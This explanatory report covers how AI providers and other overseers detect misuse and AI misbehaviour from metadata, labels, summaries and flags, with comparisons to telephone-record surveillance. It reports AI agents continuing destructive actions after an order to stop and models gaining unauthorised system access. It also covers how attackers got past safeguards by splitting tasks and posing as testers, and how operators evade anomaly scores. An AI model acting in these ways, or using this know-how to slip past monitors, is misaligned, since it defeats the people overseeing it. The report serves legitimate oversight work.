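# Overseeing AI conversations through summaries and metadata

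## What overseers see when they do not read conversations

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, try to detect when someone uses the assistant for fraud, cyberattacks or child abuse, and when the assistant causes harm that nobody asked for. Business customers, researchers, regulators and parents have similar responsibilities. Few of these people can read the conversations, because some lack permission, most lack the time, and some work under contracts that forbid it. Instead, they rely on records of when each conversation took place, how long it lasted, what it was about, and how software rated its risk.

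An *overseer* is whoever must notice the harm. The *provider* is the company that runs the AI system and first receives the conversations. *Content* means the words, images, files and tool calls exchanged in a conversation. A tool call is a request from the AI system to another program, for instance to search the web or delete a file. A *reduced record* is whatever the overseer sees in place of content.

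### The ladder of access

Reduced records differ in how much they reveal. *Metadata* is data about a conversation other than its content, such as its time, length, account, device and the names of any tools the AI system called. The instructions the AI system gave those tools count as content. A *label* is a category or score that a model assigns to a conversation after reading it. A *summary* is a short machine-written description of a conversation, an account or a group of conversations. A *cluster* is a group of conversations that software has put together because their summaries are similar; the overseer sees its title and size. A *flag* is an automatic mark that a conversation or account may need attention. It can be based on any of the other records, such as a label with a high score.

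In an invented case, a man asks an assistant late one evening to help him write to a 71-year-old widow he met on a dating site. He first asks for affectionate letters, then for one about a hospital bill he cannot pay, and then for wording that will keep her bank from asking about the transfer. This is romance fraud. The table lists what an overseer would see of it, starting with the record that reveals the least about this conversation.

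| Rung | What the overseer sees | Did a machine read the content? |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | "Write romantic and personal letters": 3,140 conversations from 2,875 accounts | Yes |
| Metadata | Start 23:14, length 41 minutes, 26 messages, 2 images, no tools, account nine days old | No |
| Flag | Possible fraud, severity high | Yes, where the flag rests on a label or summary |
| Label | Topic: personal correspondence. Fraud score: 0.83. Self-harm score: 0.01 | Yes |
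| Summary | The user asks for affectionate letters to an older person met online, then for a request for money and wording that will not alarm a bank | Yes |
| Content | The letters, the woman's name and photographs, the sum he is after | Yes |

In the cluster, the fraud can't be distinguished from three thousand love letters. The metadata shows a new account and a long evening session, which is also true of many honest users. The topic label is accurate but doesn't help identify the fraud, and only the fraud score gives any warning. The summary is the first level at which a person could tell what is going on. This order, from least to most revealing, is rough because metadata collected on one person over months can reveal more than a single summary.

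Metadata is also the only reduced record that software can produce without reading the conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to group conversations. In the tool's first step, software counts a conversation's turns directly, but a model has to read the conversation to extract its topic. Labels, summaries, and clusters built on summaries all require a model to read the content first. So when a provider offers oversight "without reading" conversations, it usually means that no human reads them.

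OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) clearly separates content from safety signals, but the company's data documentation for developers uses "metadata" inconsistently. One passage counts the outputs of classifiers (models that sort text into categories) as "metadata derived from that customer content". Another places metadata in the "system data" that contains no customer content. A provider that promises to keep only metadata could therefore still keep scores from a classifier that processed every word. That may be acceptable to a user who mainly fears a stranger reading their conversations, but less so to one who worries about what stays attached to their account, since a label can be kept after the text is deleted.

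### Reasons for withholding content

Users tell AI systems about their illnesses, marriages and unreleased products, and privacy is the first reason Tamkin and colleagues give for not having people read the conversations. They also say that the work is repetitive and can expose reviewers to distressing material, and that millions of messages arrive each day, far more than a human team could analyse.

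A hypothetical service, used as an example throughout the rest of this report, has 1,000,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are seriously harmful. At two minutes per conversation, reading one day's traffic would take about 33,000 hours, or more than 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Nearly all of them would read none of the 100 harmful conversations.

Contracts are another reason overseers may not read conversations. Under *zero data retention*, the provider agrees not to store a customer's content after answering. OpenAI's version also keeps the content from its staff, though automated checks still run on each request as it comes in. OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover ordinary users on its Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

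These agreements leave gaps in the reduced records too. Tamkin and colleagues left all business customers out of their published analysis of how people use Claude. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) reports that, for safety investigations, the company also runs the tool on part of the traffic that other firms' software sends directly to its models, but excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. An overseer using a map of clusters should ask which customers were left out, because the map won't show that.

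Encryption can also prevent staff from reading conversations. OpenAI is developing an option in which it stores a customer's content in encrypted form and the customer controls the keys, with no copy held by OpenAI personnel. The company's automated systems can still process the content and return limited signals. An end-to-end encrypted messaging service can pass along text its servers cannot read, but an ordinary AI service has to process the text to answer it.

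All of these barriers have exceptions. The law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as apparent abuse material, even for customers with zero retention.

### Who the overseers are

A provider's safety team usually has the widest view. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says that its team uses classifiers that watch for particular kinds of violation during a conversation, topic clusters, summaries of single interactions that a model then analyses for concerns about the whole account, and unusual spikes in account activity. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, introduced the layered summaries and describes them as early research with room to improve. Human review supplements all of these. Access differs even within one company.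 Analysts who study general patterns of use with Clio see only clusters, whereas authorised safety staff can follow a suspicious cluster to individual accounts and review them. Moving from a reduced record to reading content or acting on an account is called *escalation*.

Business customers used to have little role in this oversight, but in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced designs that give them a large one. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, not the conversation. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar split, in which automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic and send flags straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee needs to look. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise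 Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says customers objected only to who did the reviewing, not to review itself. Banks, law firms and drug companies often work under rules about who may see what information.

The arrangement suits cases where someone has stolen an employee's credentials, since the customer wants to catch the thief. It looks weaker when the customer is misusing the model, because the only people who can read the evidence work for the customer. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to act knowing only a category and a severity, unless the customer chose to share more.

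Outside researchers mostly get the totals and clusters that providers publish. Privacy is one reason for this, and Tamkin and colleagues mention another, that usage data could give competitors information about a provider's customers. Some researchers get closer access, but it is narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week pilot in which the research group's staff work on site and review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations to see how well these capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he would grant.

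Regulators receive documents from AI companies. In the European Union, companies that sign the *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI commit to reporting on their models and on serious incidents to the AI Office, which supervises such models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the Code as voluntary, and the Commission says its safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Measure 3.5 of that chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis techniques" among eleven examples of how to monitor a model after release. Signatories commit to considering the examples but don't have to use any particular one, and the measure sets no standard for how much harm the monitoring must catch. The AI Office does receive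 some raw text, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant model evaluation, but these come from tests rather than the public's conversations.

Parents usually see less than most other overseers. They see how many hours a child uses the AI and perhaps get an alert that the child may be in danger. Unlike a provider's own team, parents, regulators and most researchers rely on records whose contents someone else chose, and they have little means of checking those records against the conversations.

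### Misuse by people and misbehaviour by the AI

Anthropic gives two reasons for its monitoring, misuse and "autonomous misbehavior", which require different evidence. The romance fraud is misuse, because a person uses the assistant for a harmful aim. In cases of autonomous misbehavior, the user may be blameless or may be the victim. OpenAI gives the example of a system that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. Autonomous misbehavior also happens outside the laboratory. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

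Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, to tidy a shared drive. Halfway through, an employee tells it to stop, but it keeps deleting files. The account data raises no concern, because the account is two years old and belongs to a respectable firm. A classifier trained to spot harmful requests finds nothing, because neither request was harmful. The metadata shows 212 calls to a deletion tool after the user's last message, but it would look the same if the agent were still doing a long job it had been told to do. Whether a summary helps depends on the question used to produce it. One question Tamkin and colleagues used was what task the model "is being asked to perform", and the correct answer here is "organise files", whatever the agent went on to do. An overseer who wants to know how the AI behaved has to ask for a summary of what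 it did.

Anthropic's classifiers are Claude models, and Claude carries out the steps of Clio. This matters little when the target is a dishonest customer, but when the target is Claude, the model writing the record is related to the model under suspicion, and both may miss the same problems.

### Four numbers for judging a flag

For either target, the overseer needs to know how good the flags are. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are harmful. In the invented service it is 100 in 1,000,000, or one conversation in 10,000. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful cases that the software flags, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

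Suppose 100 of a day's one million conversations are harmful, and the software flags 500 conversations, including 50 of the harmful ones. The detection rate is 50%, because the software caught 50 of the 100 harmful conversations. Precision is 10%, because 50 of the 500 flags were right. The false positive rate is about 0.045%, because the software wrongly flagged 450 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. A vendor would naturally quote the false positive rate because it sounds impressive, even though nine in ten of the flags a reviewer sees are mistakes.

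The base rate and the detection rate also depend on what counts as a case. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. These may be two harmless cases if each conversation is counted separately, but one harmful case if the account is counted as a whole.

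Some of the four numbers are also easier for an overseer to measure than others. A team that reads all 500 flagged conversations and judges them correctly learns that day's precision exactly. But it cannot calculate the detection rate, because the 50 harmful conversations the software missed are among the 999,500 that nobody read.

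## Detecting misuse from timing, volume and account data

Flags based on metadata take the least compute because no model has to read the text. Providers can also keep metadata even under zero data retention. These flags work best against people who need many requests or many accounts.

### What a log holds by default

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for telemetry, the records software produces about its own operation. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists what a program should record each time it calls an AI model or runs a tool for one. A span is the record of one model call or tool run, with its start and end times. The table gives the fields that matter most for oversight. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

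| Field | Status in the standard | Use to an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of operation, such as chat or tool execution | Required | Separates talk from action |
| Error type | Required if the call failed | Repeated failures can mean that someone is probing |
| Conversation ID | Required when available | Joins separate requests into one session |
| Model requested | Required when available | Reveals a sudden move to another model |
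| Input and output tokens | Recommended | Measures how much went in and came out |
| Reason the answer ended | Recommended | Separates finished answers from ones cut off at a length limit |
| Tool name | Recommended | Tells a web search from a file deletion |
| Instructions, messages, tool arguments, tool results | Opt-in | Content |

By default, software that follows the standard leaves out everything in the last row. Developers can attach content to the span, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference in the span. With separate storage, most staff can work from the metadata while a few investigators have permission to follow the reference to the content.

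Under the default, a log can still contain content. Developers write the tool names and descriptions, and a name can reveal a lot about the task. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines a record for evaluations of an answer, with a score, a label and a free-text explanation. A person or program has to read the answer to fill in this record, so a log in this format can hold labels and even short summaries alongside the token counts.

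Refusals are harder to count than errors. When a model declines a request in ordinary words, it finishes its answer normally, so the log records the same reason for ending, "stop", as for a helpful reply. Unless the provider's software marks refusals separately, a model has to read the answers and label the refusals, and the count depends on those labels.

The fields in the table describe the call. They don't include the account's age, its payment method or the user's network address (the standard's address field is for the AI server). A provider has these in its sign-up, billing and connection records and must join them to the log. A business customer knows which employee made a request, but it can't see whether one stolen card is paying for accounts at several companies.

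An overseer who compares logs from two products should check which version of OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions each one follows. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and that they were still in development, with no official release, on 21 August. Older software keeps producing the older fields unless someone changes a setting.

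### Building an anomaly score

An anomaly score measures how far an activity is from normal. The overseer first picks a unit and a measure, such as requests per account per day, and then a baseline to compare the results with.

An account's past activity is a good baseline for catching a thief who has taken over an old account, because the thief's hours and volume will probably differ from the owner's. It doesn't help with a new account opened for abuse, which has no history. A patient abuser can also raise the volume a little each day, so the baseline rises too. The alternative is to compare the account with a peer group, such as accounts of similar age on the same plan.

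Then comes the deviation. Usage is very uneven, with a few accounts sending many times what the typical one sends, so it makes sense to compare ratios rather than differences. One simple score does this with logarithms:

score = log₁₀(requests ÷ peer median) ÷ spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the logarithms across the peer group. Suppose a peer group has 10,000 new business accounts, the median account sends 60 requests a day, and the spread is 0.5. About two-thirds of the accounts then send between 19 and 190 requests a day. An account that sends 900 sends 15 times the median. The logarithm of 15 is 1.18, and dividing by 0.5 gives a score of 2.4. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, about 90 of the 10,000 accounts will score that high on any given day, and most of them may just be busy.

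The last step is to link accounts. Software links any two accounts that share a payment card, a network address, a device or a schedule, then scores each connected group as though it were one customer. Suppose that an operator needs 36,000 requests a day, and that payment cards have the same median and spread as accounts, because most cards pay for a single account.

| How the operator spreads 36,000 requests | What the software scores | Requests per unit | Score |
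|---|---|---|---|
| One account | Account | 36,000 | 5.6 |
| 40 accounts | Account | 900 | 2.4 |
| 600 accounts | Account | 60 | 0.0 |
| 600 accounts on one card | Card | 36,000 | 5.6 |
| 600 accounts on 60 cards | Card | 600 | 2.0 |

When the operation uses 600 accounts, each one looks average, and only the shared payment card exposes the operation. Using sixty cards hides most of it again, but the operator then has to avoid every other link between the accounts, including a common schedule, which takes money and effort. A company that buys 600 seats for its staff on one card also scores 5.6, so someone still has to find out what each unusual group is.

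A shared payment card is stronger evidence that two accounts are connected than a shared network address, which thousands of strangers may use. A sensible system therefore gives more weight to links that are rare among unrelated accounts. Software can also link accounts that make similar requests, which belongs with the methods for grouping conversations.

### The distillation campaigns

*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a real case similar to that of the 600 accounts. It accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but here it broke Anthropic's terms and regional restrictions.

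The average is about 670 exchanges per account over the whole period, which would not necessarily look odd in a single account. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

The links between accounts were more useful. The accounts in DeepSeek's campaign had identical patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which an operator spreads work over many accounts to increase throughput and avoid detection. Anthropic also used metadata to help trace some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek and match others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, though it does not say which fields it used.

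MiniMax's campaign was the largest, at over 13 million exchanges, and Anthropic detected it while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, the operators moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours. Once investigators have linked the accounts, they can detect such a shift from model names and request counts alone.

The purpose of the requests was visible only in their content. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces training data. Others asked for versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. But a single prompt could look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of one that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning, which any business might send. It became evidence when variations arrived tens of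 thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Anthropic therefore needed both content and metadata to reach its finding, and it does not say which first made it suspicious.

The labs bought their access from proxy services, which resell Claude and other models. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The mixing makes the traffic look more ordinary, and it means that shutting down the network also cuts off people who only wanted a chatbot. Some of the traffic came through other companies' cloud platforms, where the model provider may never see the payment details. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with cloud companies and other AI labs.

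Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it published no error rate for its detection. Its accusations have some outside support. Just Security reports that in the same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which speed was the striking signal. The company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

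Anthropic concluded from the tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Timestamps and token counts are enough to show all of these. At its peak Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate human hackers could not match. (Anthropic first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) Claude took in much more data than it wrote out, which suggested that it was sifting through material rather than writing explanations for a human reader. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next stage.

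Sending several requests a second and reading far more than is written are not enough to show an attack, since a coding agent working through a company's files can do both. The attackers' tools would not have shown one either, because they were mostly standard security-testing software that professional testers also use. Investigators needed the content of the conversations to learn that the data was stolen and whose systems it came from.

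Individual pieces of content were misleading here too, this time by design. The attackers split the work into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation, and they told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Metadata captures persistence well. A security test for one client usually has a limited scope, whereas this activity went on against many organisations at once. But a signal that depends on persistence comes late, and some of the targets had already lost data by the time the attack was detected.

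### What ordinary automation looks like

Speed and volume mostly indicate automation, so an overseer needs to know what innocent automation looks like. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API, which other firms' software uses to call Claude.

The researchers measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks something or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. An alarm set at 25 minutes would have gone off for fewer than one run in a thousand in September and for more than that by January, even with no increase in misuse. After mid-January, the longest runs became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled.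 A baseline therefore needs to be recalculated regularly, because both the product and its users change.

Flagging Claude Code accounts that approve every action automatically would affect experienced users most. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users no longer checking every step and instead watching for trouble, but says they may also be taking on harder tasks, which need more correction.

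Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which API requests belong to the same session, so it had to study each tool call alone. OpenTelemetry's conversation ID would help, but only where the customer's software supplies and shares one. To estimate risk, Anthropic had Claude read 998,481 tool calls in context and score each from 1 to 10, so the scores are labels based on content, not metadata. Even with the content, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades that agents ordered ever took place. The riskiest groups also included apparent theft of access keys, though Anthropic believes that many of these cases were security evaluations.

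### Innocent anomalies

Many of the agents in that study would get a high anomaly score while doing nothing wrong. Some check the health of a computer system at regular intervals, and others watch an inbox for urgent messages or send meeting reminders. Agents like these can run unattended all night at a steady rate. Claude gave the health checks an average of 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

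Unusual activity and links between accounts can have innocent explanations too. Thousands of people can share one internet address through a university, an office, a mobile network or a VPN, a service that hides a user's own address. Students with the same deadline will send a burst of similar requests on the same evening. A school or an employer may pay for everyone's accounts with one card. An account that suddenly appears in another country at an odd hour may belong to someone on holiday.

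The provider can reduce these mistakes by comparing organisations with each other instead of with single users, and by asking business customers in advance what automation they plan to run. It can also require two independent links before it treats accounts as a group, such as a shared card and requests that start at the same second every hour. Abusers can exploit each of these measures, for example by describing a plausible business on a form. Whether a flag is worth a reviewer's time depends on how often similar flags turn out to be misuse, which a high anomaly score does not establish.

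### Topics in encrypted traffic

The standard log fields are mostly totals for a whole call. Finer records of size and timing reveal much more, including the conversation's topic. AI services usually stream an answer, sending it in pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words in each piece but hardly changes its size, so an internet provider, or whoever runs the wifi in a café, can see the size of each piece and the time between pieces.

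McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether that sequence reveals what the user asked about. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and captured the encrypted traffic. For each model, they trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions and tested them on 20 versions that the classifiers had not seen.

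Their measure averages precision over all detection rates. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and they put random guessing at 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest best score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Size was usually more informative than timing. With Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100.0% from sizes alone and 64.3% from timing alone.

In that data, money-laundering questions made up almost half of the total. The researchers also projected their results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the target topic, close to the base rate in the hypothetical service. For 17 models, they projected 100% precision at a detection rate of 20%. The test is too small to support such an exact figure. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.026%,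 the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, it would raise about 2.6 false alarms and an average of 0.2 correct ones for every 10,000 unrelated conversations, so its precision would be 7%. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

The test questions were also paraphrases of the training questions, and the researchers tried only this topic. Asking about the topic doesn't establish an offence, since a bank's compliance officer might ask the same question. However, the study used single questions, and an eavesdropper would get more data from a long conversation or from many conversations by one user.

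OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the researchers had collected their data. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random padding to each piece of an answer. In the study's tests on GPT-4o mini, padding, sending tokens in groups of five, and inserting fake packets each lowered the classifier's result by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sent 60 prompts in six categories, such as code generation and summarisation, to ten models that they ran themselves. A classifier using the detailed pattern of the response identified the category of an unseen prompt 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. It was right 37% of the time using only the volume of the response. Both figures are probably higher than the method would achieve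 in practice, because real users' requests do not fall into six known categories. The gap between them is still a reason for a provider that wants to avoid recording topics to keep totals for each call and discard the timing of individual tokens.

An employer could use traffic patterns to infer what staff ask an AI system without decrypting anything. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which presents a tool for finding AI agents that employees run without permission, warns that inferring topics this way comes close to looking at content. It also notes that the method gives only a probable answer and does not identify the user.

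### Harms that leave a trace and harms that do not

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, compared kinds of misuse directly. They ran AI agents through 3,114 tasks, 416 of them cyberattacks or related misuse, and recorded the encrypted traffic. They then tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on 209 held-back runs, 20 of them malicious. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs. All 13 were right more than 90% of the time, but that means little because calling every run harmless would also have been right 90% of the time.

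Four methods caught nearly every attempt to break into a website, but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or worked on escaping from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs safely. Attacking a website produces distinctive traffic because the agent has to scan the site and send it hostile requests. An agent writing malicious code just exchanges text with a model, as it would when writing ordinary code. Some methods did better across all three kinds of attack, and one caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs with two false alarms. So writing malicious code and working on a sandbox escape do leave some trace, at least in a laboratory where similar tasks recur, though 20 cases are too few to show how strong it is.

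The same reasoning extends to other harms.

| Harm | Likely trace in metadata | What the metadata leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Resale or distillation through many accounts | Shared cards, matching schedules, high combined volume | Whether the group is one honest organisation |
| Automated break-in | Long activity at machine speed, many tool calls | Whether the owner of the system agreed to a test |
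| Use of a stolen account | Sudden change in address, hours or volume | Whether the owner is travelling or has a new project |
| Agent that ignores an order to stop | Tool calls after the user's last message | Whether that message was an order to stop |
| One dangerous answer | None | Everything |
| Slow manipulation of a user | At most, long and frequent sessions | Whether the conversations do harm |
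| Bad advice in an ordinary chat | None | Everything |

The harms in the upper rows require repetition, speed or a change of habit. How easily romance fraud can be detected depends largely on its scale. One man with one account and a few victims looks like any other evening user. If a criminal business runs 50 accounts in shifts from one office, the accounts may share cards, addresses and working hours, which software can use to link them.

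Timing, volume and account data can miss misuse that takes only one exchange. Someone who asks how to make a poison may send a single short question and get back a page of text, which looks the same in a log as a request for a cooking recipe. If the person never returns, there is no further activity to check for a pattern.

Slow manipulation involves repetition, but the harm comes from what the chatbot says, which metadata doesn't record. Suppose a chatbot spends months encouraging a lonely man to distrust his family. The metadata shows an hour of conversation every night. That can reveal a good deal about his life, as telephone records can, but it would look the same if he were practising Spanish.

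Bad advice is the hardest problem to detect from metadata, because neither the user nor the assistant has to behave unusually. For example, a woman with a two-year-old account asks how much of a painkiller she can safely take with her other medicine, and the assistant gives her a dose that is too high. The exchange lasts 40 seconds, and the correct answer would have taken the same time and number of tokens.

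## What telephone records revealed and what they missed

Telephone companies have recorded who called whom for as long as they have billed by the call, but they have seldom recorded what anyone said. Police, intelligence agencies and the companies themselves have therefore had decades to learn how useful metadata is without content. Metadata worked well against people who stole phone service but poorly for finding unknown terrorists.

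A call record holds the two numbers, the time and length of the call, and a few details such as whether the call was toll-free. In *Fraud Detection in Telecommunications* (2009), the AT&T statisticians Becker, Volinsky and Wilks describe how the company searched billions of these records. Phone companies make the records for billing, so they are thorough, but each one normally arrives only after the call ends. The log of a request to an AI system also has a time, a size and an account, but it has no equivalent of the number called, which connects every call record to a second party.

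### Following contacts from a known number

Contact chaining starts from a phone number that investigators already suspect, called the seed. An analyst lists every number that exchanged calls with the seed (the first hop), then every number that exchanged calls with those (the second hop). The table shows how many phone numbers this takes in if everyone is in touch with 100 others and no two people share a contact.

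| Hop | New numbers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 100 × 99 = 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Third | 9,900 × 99 = 980,100 | 990,100 |

Shared friends lower the count, but busy phone numbers raise it. If the suspect once called a pharmacy that takes calls from 20,000 customers, the second hop includes all of them. Stanford computer scientists Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell estimated in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016) that two hops from a single seed could reach about 25,000 people.

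Houssiau, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2023), in *Detrimental network effects in privacy*, studied a month of real records from 1.4 million phone users. They picked 0.01% of the phones at random, about 140, and measured how much of the network's communications they could expose by following those phones' contacts. Two hops exposed 18.6%, and three hops exposed 86.6%. Real suspects often know each other, so 140 of them might expose less than 140 strangers would.

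The US government cut its limit from three hops to two after Edward Snowden disclosed its surveillance in 2013. Mutchler told Stanford News (2016) that a shorter time window could reduce the number of people further. How far back anyone can look also depends on how long companies must keep the records. The European Union required them to keep call records for six months to two years, until its Court of Justice struck down the law in 2014. In 2025 the European Commission consulted on a replacement.

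### What five people's calls gave away

The same Stanford study is the best evidence of how much call records reveal about a person. More than 800 volunteers installed an Android app that copied their phones' call and text logs, which covered over 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. The logs held phone numbers, times and lengths. The researchers then searched for the numbers' owners in public listings such as Yelp and Facebook. With software alone, they identified the owners of about a third of the numbers they tried.

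Once the phone numbers in someone's records are identified, a few calls can be enough to infer something private about that person. One volunteer received a long call from a cardiology group, answered short calls from a pharmacy, and called the hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another called a home improvement shop, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a shop selling cannabis accessories, all within three weeks. MindBlog (2016) lists the other inferences: a relapse of multiple sclerosis, an interest in buying a rifle, and an abortion.

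The researchers confirmed the heart condition and the rifle from public sources. They did not ask the other three volunteers, because the matters were too sensitive, so those inferences are plausible but unconfirmed. The volunteer who called locksmiths and a hydroponics dealer could have lost some keys and been growing tomatoes, though the call to the last shop makes that less likely. The researchers call their dataset "small and unrepresentative" and their machine-learning methods "relatively rudimentary", in a passage that Boing Boing (2016) quotes. An agency with everyone's names and records would presumably make better inferences.

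### The search for unknown terrorists

Under orders from a secret court, the US National Security Agency (NSA) collected the call records of major American phone companies in bulk every day and kept them for five years. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US government agency, reviewed the programme in 2014. The programme aimed to identify communications "among known and unknown terrorism suspects", according to the Board's summary as reproduced in Barnold Law's *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014). Analysts could start a chain of contacts only from a number they had reasonable grounds to link to a terrorist group. In 2012 they used fewer than 300 of these seed numbers.

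The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation's outcome. In seven years the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, a taxi driver in San Diego who sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the Board thought the FBI might well have found him anyway. Three of the five members concluded that the programme lacked a legal basis and should end; the other two disagreed.

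The agency had also broken its own rules. In 2009 the government admitted to the court that the NSA had been comparing each day's new records with an alert list of about 17,800 numbers, only about 1,900 of which had met the required standard of suspicion.

Officials had a serious case for the programme. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NSA intercepted calls to a safe house in Yemen without realising that the caller, a future hijacker, was in San Diego. A database covering several phone companies would have held the American records of those calls, and analysts could have searched it in minutes. Officials also valued searches that found nothing, because these let investigators stop looking for accomplices inside the country. John Inglis, then the NSA's deputy director, compared the programme to an insurance policy.

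The Board replied that the agencies had already known enough about the hijacker to find him but had failed to share it, and that a targeted request could have produced the same records. A search that finds no calls also offers little reassurance, because people might meet in person or use an encrypted app. The insurance argument is harder to answer, because large attacks are so rare that seven years without a success does not prove the eighth would have been the same. But the same argument would justify almost any collection of records, however much harm it did.

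Congress ended bulk collection in 2015. Under the replacement program, the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA asked for those within two hops of an approved seed. In 2018 the NSA still received 434 million records from 11 targets, covering about 19 million distinct phone numbers, according to the intelligence agencies' transparency report.

The new programme cost about $100 million over four years, according to the Board's second report, in 2020. The NSA wrote 15 intelligence reports from it. Eleven repeated what the FBI already had in its records, and two more contained information it had received in other ways. The remaining two gave the FBI new information. After receiving one, it vetted a person and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

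The Board found no deliberate abuse this time, but the data was faulty. Phone companies had sent the NSA records it had no authority to receive, and the agency could not separate them from the rest. In 2018 it began deleting everything it had collected under the programme since 2015. After more errors, the NSA stopped using the programme in early 2019. The programme's legal authority lapsed the next year.

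Telephone records could expose a stranger's heart condition but did little to expose a plot, because the Stanford researchers had an easier task than investigators. They could pick the volunteers with the most telling calls, and a hotline for heart monitors has a public name and one obvious kind of caller. Conspirators call private numbers, as everyone does, and no pattern of calls is unique to them. Chaining leaves an investigator with thousands of contacts and no way to rank them except by closeness to the seed, and the closest are often people the FBI already knows. Without a seed, the search cannot start. Metadata can therefore severely invade people's privacy and still be poor at detecting plots. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* (2020) criticizes mass surveillance on both grounds, and calls the idea that metadata solves the privacy problem at least partly flawed.

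### How AT&T caught fraud

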